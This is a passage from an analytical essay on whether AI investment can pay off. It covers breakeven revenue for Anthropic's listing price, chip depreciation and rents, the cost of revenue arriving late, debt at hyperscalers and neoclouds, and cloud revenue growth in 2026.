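The next table starts from the listing value of $1.49 trillion, which requires $895 billion of revenue in ten years, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Favourable case | Breakeven revenue | Unfavourable case | Breakeven revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (30%) | 40% | $671 billion | 20% | $1,342 billion |
| Terminal multiple (14.4) | 20 | $644 billion | 10 | $1,288 billion |
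| Cost of capital (10%), same multiple | 8% | $745 billion | 12% | $1,071 billion |
| Cost of capital (10%), multiple adjusted | 8% | $536 billion | 12% | $1,371 billion |
| Years to maturity (10) | 5 | $555 billion | 15 | $1,441 billion |

The cost of capital appears twice because it also affects the multiple. If investors want 12% a year instead of 10%, they will pay less in 2036 for each dollar of profit, so the multiple falls from 14.4 to about 11. With that effect included, one extra percentage point on the cost of capital raises breakeven revenue by 25%. Margin would have to fall from 30% to 24% to have the same effect. Per percentage point, breakeven revenue is therefore most sensitive to the cost of capital.

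The profit margin is the least certain assumption. By Damodaran's count, Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in the first half of 2026, though it claimed an operating profit for one recent quarter. The forecast of a 30% margin therefore has little history to support it. If competition between AI developers held the margin to 10%, breakeven revenue would be $2.7 trillion.

Optimistic assumptions are easiest to hide in the terminal multiple. Webull, a brokerage, cites analyst Chan Ahn's estimate that a $2 trillion price breaks even with only $725 billion of revenue by 2036. Ahn uses the same 10% cost of capital as Damodaran and a lower margin (25%, measured in free cash flow), so their estimates differ mainly because of Ahn's terminal multiple of 25. At a 10% cost of capital, 25 times free cash flow is a fair price only if that cash flow grows by nearly 6% a year forever,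 which is faster than most economists expect the US economy to grow, even including inflation. The multiple is easier to defend if investors in 2036 want only an 8% return from a company that is mature by then, because the growth needed falls to just under 4%.

Ahn's figure rises to about $950 billion at a 13% cost of capital. The formula gives $830 billion at the lower rate and $1,090 billion at 13%. Both of Ahn's figures are about an eighth lower, perhaps because Ahn's model also counts cash the company produces before 2036.

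The multiple matters even more when the target date is nearer. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an online calculator, described in *Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?* (Etzioni, 2026), that values Anthropic from its 2028 revenue, its profit margin and a multiple of profit. According to the Reuters story, Anthropic forecasts 2028 revenue of $190 to $200 billion, which would yield a profit of about $58 billion at a 30% margin. An investor who bought at the listing price and wants a 10% annual return needs the company to be worth about 31 times that profit in 2028, more than double Damodaran's multiple. Buyers in 2028 will pay that much only if they still expect fast growth. If Anthropic meets its forecast, its revenue must then grow by about 21% a year to reach the $895 billion by 2036.

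An analyst can also fix the revenue and solve for the return:

r = (R_T × margin × terminal multiple / V)^(1/T) − 1

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates the ten-year return from buying Anthropic at $2 trillion, assuming that after next year revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, which matches the slowest of eight growth rates measured in the company's filing, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. The return depends heavily on next year's revenue because all later growth builds on it.

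In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, rejects the whole exercise. He argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago. He suspects that the difference between a valuation of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion comes from assuming perpetual growth of 3.5% instead of 3%. That is an exaggeration, since at a 10% cost of capital this change moves the terminal multiple by only 8%. His main point is sound, as the table of assumptions shows, but it counts more against a forecast of what Anthropic is worth than against a breakeven calculation, which does not predict revenue. A buyer can use a breakeven calculation to see what has to happen and judge whether that is believable. Of the formula's inputs, only the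 price is known. The margin, the multiple, the cost of capital and the date are all assumptions, so the breakeven figure should be a range. For the listing price, that range is roughly $500 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years.

### The big market delusion

One company's breakeven revenue may look achievable even when the combined breakeven revenue of the company and its rivals does not. Damodaran calls this the big market delusion. Suppose a market will reach $2 trillion a year and investors value each of six companies as if it will win 30% of it. Each valuation is defensible, because some company may well win 30%. Together, the six prices require $3.6 trillion of revenue in a $2 trillion market. This can happen without anyone making a foolish forecast, because each founder and investor studies one company and has little reason to add up the others.

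Large market estimates make the mistake easier. Companies that are about to list often publish a total addressable market, the yearly revenue they would have if they won every possible customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's figure was $30 trillion, about the size of the US economy. The listing price requires only 3% of that. Damodaran told excessreturnspod, in *Aswath Damodaran on Valuing SpaceX and AI*, that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, put its AI market at $26 trillion in its prospectus. The two estimates cover largely the same customers, and OpenAI, Google and others are competing for them too.

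Damodaran's own estimates of the market are much smaller. By his reasoning, as Montgomery Investment Management describes it, publicly traded companies around the world spent about $65 trillion on operating costs in 2025, but AI competes mainly for the part that pays for labour because it cannot replace materials such as rubber or wheat. If AI remains a productivity tool in a few industries, the market is worth less than $1 trillion a year. If it replaces workers broadly and worldwide, the market exceeds $10 trillion. The listing price would require revenue equal to about 9% of the largest market or nearly all of the smallest.

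For the whole industry, Damodaran used a combined value of $5 trillion for companies that sell AI products and services, counting only the AI part of companies with other businesses. With the after-tax margin lowered to 20%, the companies together would need $5 trillion of annual revenue in ten years or more than $8 trillion in fifteen. These figures imply a multiple of about 13, slightly lower than in the Anthropic example. Revenue would have to grow by 38% a year for ten years, or 28% a year for fifteen, from today's run rate of around $200 billion.

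The lower margin matters as much as the market's size. With the 30% margin and 14.4 multiple from the Anthropic example, the industry would need only $3 trillion in revenue in ten years. An investor in one company can argue that its models are good enough to command premium prices, but it is harder to believe that every company will charge them while competing for the same customers.

Since August, OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation and Anthropic's December price, the two companies are worth $3.4 trillion together, which leaves only $1.6 trillion of the $5 trillion for the AI businesses of Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and hundreds of start-ups. On the assumptions of the Anthropic example, OpenAI and Anthropic together need about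 $2 trillion of revenue in ten years, or about $3 trillion at a 20% margin.

These sums would be hard to reach, but they do not prove that investors have fallen for the delusion. Revenue of $5 trillion is within Damodaran's range for the market and equals about 8% of what public companies now spend on operations. To earn that much, AI would have to take over a considerable amount of paid work, which a productivity tool for programmers and office staff would not do. The $5 trillion counts application makers' payments to model developers twice, so end customers would have to pay somewhat less.

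### How uncertainty can raise a fair price

The growth rates above are what a company needs if its future is certain. The financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed that uncertainty about growth can itself make a share more valuable, because growth compounds and a good surprise therefore adds more revenue than an equally large bad surprise removes.

A company with revenue of $68 billion that grows by 29% a year for ten years reaches $868 billion. If growth is instead equally likely to be 19% or 39% a year, the average growth rate is still 29%, but revenue reaches either $387 billion or $1,831 billion, for an average of $1,109 billion. Uncertainty about growth therefore raises expected revenue by 28%. Shareholders gain in full from the good outcome and can lose no more than they paid for their shares.

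Pástor and Veronesi first set out the theory in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003). It predicts that young companies should trade at high prices relative to the book value of their assets, and that these ratios should fall as investors learn how profitable the companies are. Their data on American shares fit both predictions. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), they calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be about future profitability to justify the prices of technology shares at their peak in 2000. They found the necessary uncertainty high but plausible. It would also help explain why those shares were so volatile, because investors who are unsure about distant profits react strongly to news. Uncertainty raised prices most when investors demanded little extra return for holding shares.

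Anthropic's breakeven revenue of $895 billion is the average needed across all possible outcomes, and the typical outcome can be much lower. Suppose the company's average growth rate over the decade follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The median outcome then needs to be only about $540 billion, or growth of 23% a year. The listing price would be fair even though Anthropic would have a 69% chance of falling short of $895 billion, so a later shortfall would not prove that the price was wrong in 2026.

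The argument depends on very large successes being possible. In this example, about 15% of the outcomes exceed $1.5 trillion of revenue, Damodaran's best case. If market size or competition rules out revenue above that, average revenue falls to about $685 billion, and the shares are worth about a quarter less. The argument is also limited by the big market delusion, in which investors overestimate competing companies' combined chances of success. If two companies each have a 50% chance of winning all of a $1 trillion prize, each can be worth $500 billion. Investors who give each a 70% chance overpay for the pair, however uncertain the outcome.

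Uncertainty can also lower prices. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi argued that when a technology is new and small, investors can protect themselves by owning many other assets. If the whole economy adopts it, a disappointment would hurt everyone at once, so investors demand a higher return and prices fall, even though the technology has succeeded. This effect could be large because breakeven revenue is more sensitive to the cost of capital than to any other assumption. If the cost of capital rose from 10% to 12% and expected revenue stayed at $895 billion, Anthropic's value would fall from $1.49 trillion to about $970 billion.

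A weakness of the theory is that investors cannot observe uncertainty directly, so someone who wants to defend a high price can usually assume enough uncertainty to justify it. Pástor and Veronesi partly addressed this by checking that the uncertainty they needed also matched how much the shares moved. An investor who applies the argument to AI companies should do the same, and should state the probability they assign to revenues larger than any company has yet reached.

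### Companies that already earn large profits

Some AI companies' prices depend much less on distant growth. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion a year at that rate. If half of that is profit after tax, somewhat less than its recent margin, Nvidia earns about $232 billion a year. Damodaran's example values a mature company at 14.4 times profit, which would make Nvidia worth $3.3 trillion even if it grew only 3% a year. If investors value Nvidia at $5 trillion, a round number for illustration, its present profits justify about two thirds of the price. Growth of about 8% a year for ten years would justify the rest, provided Nvidia pays all its profit to shareholders as it earns it. Anthropic does not yet reliably make a profit, so its price depends entirely on future profits.

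Investors in Anthropic need to ask whether customers will eventually pay many times what they pay now. The risk for Nvidia's owners is that today's profit will not last, because hyperscalers and AI developers may not keep buying chips at the present rate. Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' capital spending, and those companies can cut their orders quickly. If Nvidia's sales and profit halved and then grew by 3% a year, the same multiple would value it at about $1.7 trillion, a third of the $5 trillion. A breakeven calculation that assumes current profit is secure leaves out this risk.

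## How soon the revenue must arrive

The owner of a data centre can recover its cost only while the equipment earns money. Customers who arrive after the chips have become obsolete will pay for newer chips instead. The horizon is the time between committing capital and the last date at which revenue can repay it. It depends on how long construction takes, how long the chips stay useful, the cost of capital, and how long lenders and shareholders will wait.

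Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August that some customers secure land, power and building shells two to three years ahead, according to *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026).

The chips usually go in last, so a company that times its purchases well pays interest on the building during construction but loses none of the chips' working life. If it commits its money today, switches the chips on in eighteen months and runs them for five years, all the revenue from them must arrive within six and a half years. In practice, revenue must start well before the end of that period, because if it began only in the final year, a single year's revenue would have to repay the whole investment.

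### The cost of a late start

Take $100 of chips that last five years, and investors who want 10% a year. If revenue starts at once, the chips must earn $26.4 a year after running costs, by the same payback sum as before. If revenue starts d years late, the sum becomes:

A = K × (1+r)^d × r / (1 − (1+r)^−(n−d))

K is the amount spent, r the cost of capital and n the useful life. After a one-year delay, the owner needs $34.7 a year, because the amount owed has grown from $100 to $110 and only four years remain to repay it. The amount needed each year rises to $48.7 after a two-year delay, $76.7 after three years and $161 after four.

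A one-year delay raises the requirement by 32%, more because of lost working life than because of interest. Interest alone would raise it by 10%, and repaying over four years instead of five raises it by a further 20%. The cost of capital therefore has little effect on the increase, which is 28% at a 5% cost of capital and 35% at 15%. The asset's life has a large effect, as the table shows for $100 spent at a 10% cost of capital.

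| Useful life | Needed each year, on time | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40.2 | $63.4 | $133.1 |
| 5 years | $26.4 | $34.7 | $48.7 |
| 6 years | $23.0 | $29.0 | $38.2 |
| 20 years | $11.7 | $13.2 | $14.8 |
| Forever | $10.0 | $11.0 | $12.1 |

A share price behaves like the last row, because a share is a claim on a business with no fixed end. A five-year chip, by contrast, must earn its revenue within its five-year life. For a share, each year's delay raises breakeven revenue by about 10%. At its listing price, Anthropic needs about $895 billion of yearly revenue in ten years. If its market matures one year later, it needs $985 billion, but the growth rate it must sustain falls slightly, from 29% to 27.5% a year, because it has an extra year to get there.

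Buildings fall in between, and so does optical fibre, which telecoms companies greatly overbuilt in the 1990s. According to *AI Capex Arms Race*, only 5% of the installed fibre was in use by 2001, and the network took about a decade to reach capacity, with several dozen bankruptcies along the way. The cables were still usable when the traffic came, but it came too late for the people who had paid for them, since a ten-year wait means a 20-year asset must earn about 3.6 times as much revenue. In *AI's Shot Clock*, an investor's essay, Chai (2025) estimates that chips make up about two thirds of a data centre's cost and argues that an industry with such short-lived assets cannot wait decades.

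The earlier estimate was that the industry needs $319 billion a year from customers to justify its $750 billion of yearly capital spending, if 65% of the money goes to equipment that lasts five years and the rest to buildings that last 20. If the revenue starts a year late, the industry needs $407 billion a year, and if it starts two years late, $552 billion.

Revenue rarely jumps from nothing to its full amount. Suppose the $100 of chips earn $13.2 in their first year, half of the required $26.4. They must then earn $30.5 in each of the remaining four years. That increase is much smaller than the one a full year's delay would require, but the chips must make up the shortfall while competing with newer ones.

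### Chips that wait for electricity

Revenue can be late even when customers are ready, because chips earn nothing until they have power. Sterling, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks (cabinets of recent AI chips) before final installation, with about $3 billion more arriving each month. Amazon replied that keeping hardware near its sites before installation is routine. It has not disclosed how long the racks wait, which matters more than their value. By the formula above, a three-month wait raises the revenue that five-year chips must earn by about 7%, and a six-month wait by 14%. A well-run project could absorb a three-month wait. The Amazon emails alone do not show that the waits are long enough to threaten the company's returns.

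The national estimate is more worrying. Sterling reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts, or 34%, short of the power they need through 2028. Amodei puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing at very roughly $10 to $15 billion a year, so the shortage would keep companies from running $320 to $480 billion of computing they want each year. Companies that see the shortage coming can order fewer chips and lose only the sales, but if they order the chips anyway, they also lose part of the chips' useful life.

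Microsoft's experience is closer to the first case. Fitzgerald found that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. The delay probably cost Microsoft sales, while the suppliers bore most of the cost of waiting.

The same shortage helps owners of chips already in use, since customers who cannot get new chips will rent old ones. This makes the evidence on how long chips last harder to interpret.

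### How long a chip earns

A company that assumes a longer useful life for its servers reports a higher profit, although its cash does not change. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over four years but $5,000 a year over eight.

The hyperscalers have lengthened the life they assume for their equipment from four years to five or six, which *AI Capex Arms Race* says saved them billions of dollars a year in depreciation. Amazon then partly reversed the change. It took a $920 million charge in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, and in January 2025 it cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Microsoft lengthened the lives it assumes for its data centres in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans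 to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks companies write off their servers over too many years. He estimated in November 2025 that the largest companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating their reported profits by more than 20%. If he is right about how long servers last, that dollar figure would now be too low, because spending has grown so much since then. If 65% of this year's $750 billion in spending buys servers that last three years, and companies write them off over six, they will understate depreciation by about $81 billion a year on this year's servers alone.

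Burry's critics have good evidence that AI chips, usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), keep working for years. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud switched off its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. A research cluster with 448 A100 chips, Nvidia's 2020 design, replaced only about 0.36% of them a year. The annual rate for the newer H100 was 0.82%, but that comes from 608 chips observed for less than five months, and the two groups together had only six replacements. Zeoli traces the common claim that heavily used chips fail within one to three years to a single post quoting an unnamed engineer.

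A working chip can still be worth little, because its owner must compete with newer chips that do more for the same electricity. The rental market is the best place to see this. Zeoli gives the following history for the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022:

| Date | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 |
| October 2025, one-year contracts | $1.70 |
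| March 2026, one-year contracts | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | $2.75 |

The rise since late 2025 is unusual for ageing equipment. 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes it to a shortage of Nvidia's newer chips, which sent customers back to the H100. The report cites a September rent of $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. In mid-October the median advertised rate was $3.53, but transactions averaged $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The transaction price is the better guide to what owners earn. On either measure, a four-year-old design still rents for several times the roughly $0.40 an hour that Zeoli says it costs to run.

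Customers are still renting older chips too. CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this partly to scarce power and older buildings. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, treats such rents as evidence against Burry's warning. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds a reason the demand might last: companies can run freely downloadable models on older chips, and the cheapest suitable model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has an interest in an active market for old chips.

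Second-hand prices look far worse. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DumpsterCluster* that by March 2026 an A100 that cost $12,000 at launch sold for $1,900, and a V100 that cost $10,000 sold for $60. They built a working cluster from 128 used V100s and ran a large language model on it for a year, so the chips were still useful. But they used so much more energy than newer chips that they made economic sense only where electricity was cheap.

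Zeoli puts A100 rents at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, so at 70% use a chip would earn $3,800 to $7,200 a year after running costs, at least twice its second-hand price. The most likely explanation for this gap is that customers pay for an installed chip with power, cooling and networking, which a loose chip lacks. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that companies rarely move a rack once they have installed it, so its value depends on what it earns after its first contract ends. An owner that keeps its chips running can earn much more than the resale price suggests, but a lender that seizes them may not.

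A chip's earnings vary from year to year, which neither side's number of years reflects. Zeoli calculates the earnings of an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time at the market rate. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, so the owner recovered the purchase price in about seventeen months. At current contract rates, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years.

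With a delay, that owner would have missed the chip's highest-earning years. At a 10% cost of capital, the six years of earnings were worth about $78,000 at the time of purchase. Without the first year they were worth $48,000, still more than the chip cost. Without the first two years they were worth $33,000, and the owner would have lost money even with the chip running perfectly for the other four.

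The earlier example assumed level payments, so it understates how much a delay raises the earnings a chip needs later. The A100's rent has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. If a chip's earnings fall at that rate over a five-year life, it must earn $36.4 in its first year for every $100 spent on it, instead of $26.4. If it earns nothing in the first year, the earnings it needs in every later year rise by 49%. If it earns nothing in the first two years, they more than double.

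Nvidia's B200, a newer design than the H100, could start work two years late and still repay its cost if its rent held at September's level for five years. Cao and colleagues put its price at about $75,000 as part of a complete system. By Zeoli's assumptions about use and running costs, it must rent for about $3.60 an hour to repay that over five years at 10%, or $4.60 if it starts a year late and $6.40 if it starts two years late. 정 gives its September rent as $6.75. However, the H100's rent more than halved in its first eighteen months on Zeoli's figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) takes the optimistic view that a short life usually comes with an equally short payback, and that new data centres typically bring in more than they cost after a few quarters. The H100's record supports this for chips that were running during the 2023 shortage, but is less reassuring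 for a company whose chips start work at the same time as everyone else's.

The uneven earnings also distort reported profit. Companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges $6,667 every year for the $40,000 H100. That charge equals 21% of the cash the chip earns in its first year and 56% in its last. While a company's stock of chips is growing fast, most of them are young and look very profitable. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals about 31% of a fleet's net cash when the fleet grows 50% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. The end of growth alone would therefore cut margins by about nine points, even if no chip failed and rents fell no faster than before.

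Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' useful lives reasonable but worries about how they account for changes. Under American rules, a company that shortens the life of its equipment does not correct past profits. It spreads the remaining cost over the shorter time left, so later profits bear the whole adjustment. If it has depreciated $100 of servers to $50 after three years of a planned six, and then decides they will last only five, it charges $25 in each of the last two years instead of $16.67. Cooper also notes that American rules do not require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, so investors cannot easily see which parts are short-lived.

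On present evidence, a useful life of five or six years for AI chips is defensible, and three years underestimates how long they earn money. But the chip rents that support the longer estimate come from a period of shortage. Rajgopal points out that these rents also don't show whether the owner earned enough, because a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn less on it than its investors could have earned elsewhere.

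### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

A company that rents its computing can have even less time to earn revenue than one that owns chips, because it must pay its suppliers even if its customers have not yet arrived. In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing, given that Amodei believed AI equal to "a country of geniuses" in a data centre was only a year or two away.

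Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to arrive, he would have to order now for 2027. He could order $1 trillion of computing a year, which in practice would mean committing $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. Anthropic would have to pay a $1 trillion bill with $100 billion of revenue if the growth came a year late, or with $250 billion if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

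The $800 billion case is less telling than it sounds, because Amodei set the order equal to all of the expected revenue, which left no margin for error. The one-year delay is the stronger part of the argument. If a developer expects revenue to multiply by G each year and the revenue arrives a year late, it has only 1/G of the forecast and can cover its computing bill only if the bill is no larger than that. This limit is 10% of the forecast at tenfold growth, and 36% at the 2.8-fold growth implied by Exponential View's estimates for the whole market. Ordering computing in proportion to the forecast is therefore riskier when expected growth is faster.

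Amodei also offered what he called a toy model of a developer's profit. The developer buys $100 billion of computing for the year, long before it knows what demand will be. It plans to use half to serve customers and half to train new models. The half that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the developer makes a $50 billion profit.

The developer has already paid for $100 billion of computing, so in this model it profits if it underestimated demand and loses money if it overestimated it. Suppose customers want only $90 billion of service. Serving them takes $30 billion of computing, which leaves $70 billion for training, and the company loses $10 billion. If customers want $210 billion of service, serving them takes $70 billion of computing. The company makes $110 billion but has only $30 billion of computing left for training, so it may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic's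 swing from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third shows how quickly the result can change, though errors in forecasting demand may not be the only cause.

The toy model has a buffer that the bankruptcy example lacks, because the developer breaks even as long as revenue is at least two thirds of the forecast. If revenue arrives a year late, it will be at least two thirds of the forecast only if the developer expected growth of 50% a year or less. AI companies have been growing much faster than that.

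Patel objected that Amodei was not acting as if he believed his own forecast. Patel argued that an actual country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars, since people around the world earn about $50 trillion a year in wages. If existing companies were slow to hire its AIs, they could start their own companies or work on better AI. A developer who expected this within three years should buy as much computing as possible, and would lose if it bought $300 billion a year while a competitor bought $1 trillion. Patel concluded that Anthropic's purchases were consistent with believing that trillions of dollars in value were ten years away.

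Amodei rejected that reading and distinguished between when the technology arrives and when the money does. Fortune reported that he thought revenue in the trillions might come one or two years after the technology, or at a stretch five. A new drug still needs trials and factories, and large companies take months to approve new software. He and Patel differ mainly on the length of this lag. If powerful AI could earn money without waiting for customers to reorganise, Patel would be right that Amodei should buy much more computing capacity. If the lag is uncertain by even a year, caution is rational even for someone who is almost sure the revenue will come, because a developer could go bankrupt the year before it arrives.

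However, Amodei's caution applies to one company, and the industry is making a larger bet. He estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion or more a gigawatt, the yearly cost would be over $3 trillion. Even if each company orders prudently, their combined orders can still depend on very fast revenue growth.

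Patel's second objection concerned the half of the computing that is used for training. He said a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins to a better rival. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how fast this happens, using every model version sold from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue there halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by about 96% in a year. Rivals' newer models take about four fifths of the lost share.

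This fall is in share of a market that grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year. The median leading model that was still on sale after a year earned only 8% less on OpenRouter than at the start. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the same model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. Large companies with negotiated contracts, which OpenRouter does not cover, probably switch models more slowly.

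A developer that replaces a model still carries part of what it learned into the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, so it is a mistake to spread a model's training cost over the five- or six-year life of the chips that trained it. A developer has perhaps a year to earn back the cost of a particular model, and slower market growth would shorten that further.

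### Who can afford to wait

Late revenue does less harm to a company that has other income. Among the hyperscalers, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had shortfalls. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months turned negative in the second quarter for the first time since 2023, according to Chang (2026) in *AI's payback math*. Meta had free cash flow of $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, by 王's figures. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares dropped after its latest results, which looked strong at first glance.

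These three companies still generate large amounts of cash from their ordinary business. Amazon's operations brought in about $45 billion in the quarter and Alphabet's about $42 billion. Each company could end its shortfall by ordering less equipment, as far as its existing contracts allow. If AI revenue arrives two years late, the companies will survive, but their shareholders will earn lower returns. Shareholders' patience matters mainly because it affects how much the companies are willing to spend next.

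S&P Global projects that six companies (the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX) will together have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and will not recover until about 2029, according to 王. A recovery then would not prove that the investment had paid off, because free cash flow can also rise when a company stops increasing its spending. By 2029, chips installed in 2026 will be three years old and, if their earnings follow the same pattern as the H100's, will be past most of their highest-earning years.

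Debt must be repaid on fixed dates, so borrowing shortens the time companies can wait for revenue. Bank of America's credit strategists calculated early in 2026 that capital spending would take 94% of the largest companies' operating cash after dividends and share buybacks, according to *AI Capex Arms Race*. Companies that spend more than this remaining cash must borrow, cut payments to shareholders or use their savings. Meta's long-term debt more than doubled to $58.7 billion, and JPMorgan projected $300 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI data centres in 2026. If revenue is late, a company with strong credit can usually replace a maturing bond with a new one, but this does not extend the life of the chips that the first bond paid for.

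Neoclouds have much less room, because most of their business is renting out chips they bought with borrowed money. Zeoli reports that lenders want chip-backed loans repaid in three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract, so that they get their money back while the chips are earning the most. A neocloud that borrows $100 for five years at 10% owes $26.4 a year from the start. If its revenue starts a year late, it must find the first payment elsewhere. It cannot easily sell chips to raise the money either. Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave's credit agreements, for example, exclude its servers from the assets it may sell in the ordinary course of business.

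CoreWeave came under pressure of this kind in October 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* that its shares fell and the cost of insuring its debt against default jumped. Bond yields were at their highest in more than twenty years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at the investment firm Solus, thought demand for AI remained strong but called CoreWeave one of the riskiest parts of the boom. He did not know whether rates had reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half a percentage point to get there. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, replied that its contracted sales were more than enough to cover its debts. That depends on whether its customers can pay, and some of the largest are AI developers that are themselves waiting for revenue.

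Much of what these companies owe does not yet appear as debt. A company that promises to buy or rent computing in future years generally puts the obligation on its balance sheet only when the supplier delivers, and until then discloses it in the notes to its accounts. S&P Global lists such debt-like commitments among the risks it watches. Nvidia has made large commitments of this kind to its suppliers, and Anthropic has made them to buy computing.

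OpenAI had committed more than $1 trillion over a decade by November 2025, according to Chai, who translated this into a computing bill of $295 billion in 2030. He argued that with a gross margin of 70%, computing would be 30% of revenue, so OpenAI would need about $1 trillion of revenue that year. His estimate assumes that all the computing serves customers. If half were used for training, as in Amodei's toy model, the same computing would support about $440 billion of revenue. To cover just the computing bill, OpenAI would need $295 billion of revenue within four years, more than seven times its present run rate of $40 billion.

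The research firm Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres must take in a cumulative $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return, Ma reports. It warns that more than $3.5 trillion of the spending could be exposed to write-downs by then. If revenue is about $150 billion in 2026, it would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year, to roughly $5 trillion in 2030, for the five years to add up to $8.5 trillion. The market is growing a little faster than that now, but it would have to keep up nearly the same pace for four more years from a much larger base. A 2030 deadline is also strict for equipment that companies buy in 2029 or 2030, which could still earn revenue for several years afterwards.

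## Whether the demand is real and will last

Revenue can grow fast enough to meet these deadlines only if people outside the industry will pay for far more AI than they buy today. Optimists and sceptics both have good figures, but they often use evidence of one thing to argue for another. Orders, backlog, revenue, profit and benefit to the user are separate, and each can grow without the next.

Suppose an AI developer signs a contract with a cloud company for $10 billion of computing a year for five years. The cloud company's backlog, its contracted sales not yet delivered, rises by $50 billion. Its revenue stays the same until the servers are running, and then rises by $2.5 billion a quarter. The cloud company makes a profit only if the servers cost less than that to own and run. The developer's customers benefit only if the AI is worth more to them than they pay for it. If it isn't, the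 cloud company can still collect its money for as long as investors keep funding the developer.

An order may not be firm. According to Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At $3.1 billion a month, only about $9 billion of that is certain.

### Growth at the cloud companies

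Optimists point first to revenue. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud arm, grew 39% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew 48%, according to its release *FY27 Q1*. Haranas (2026) reported that Google Cloud grew 103%.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue, billions of dollars | Growth in a year | Operating profit, billions of dollars | Operating profit a year earlier |
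|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 | 11.4 |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | Not published | Not published |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 3.6 |

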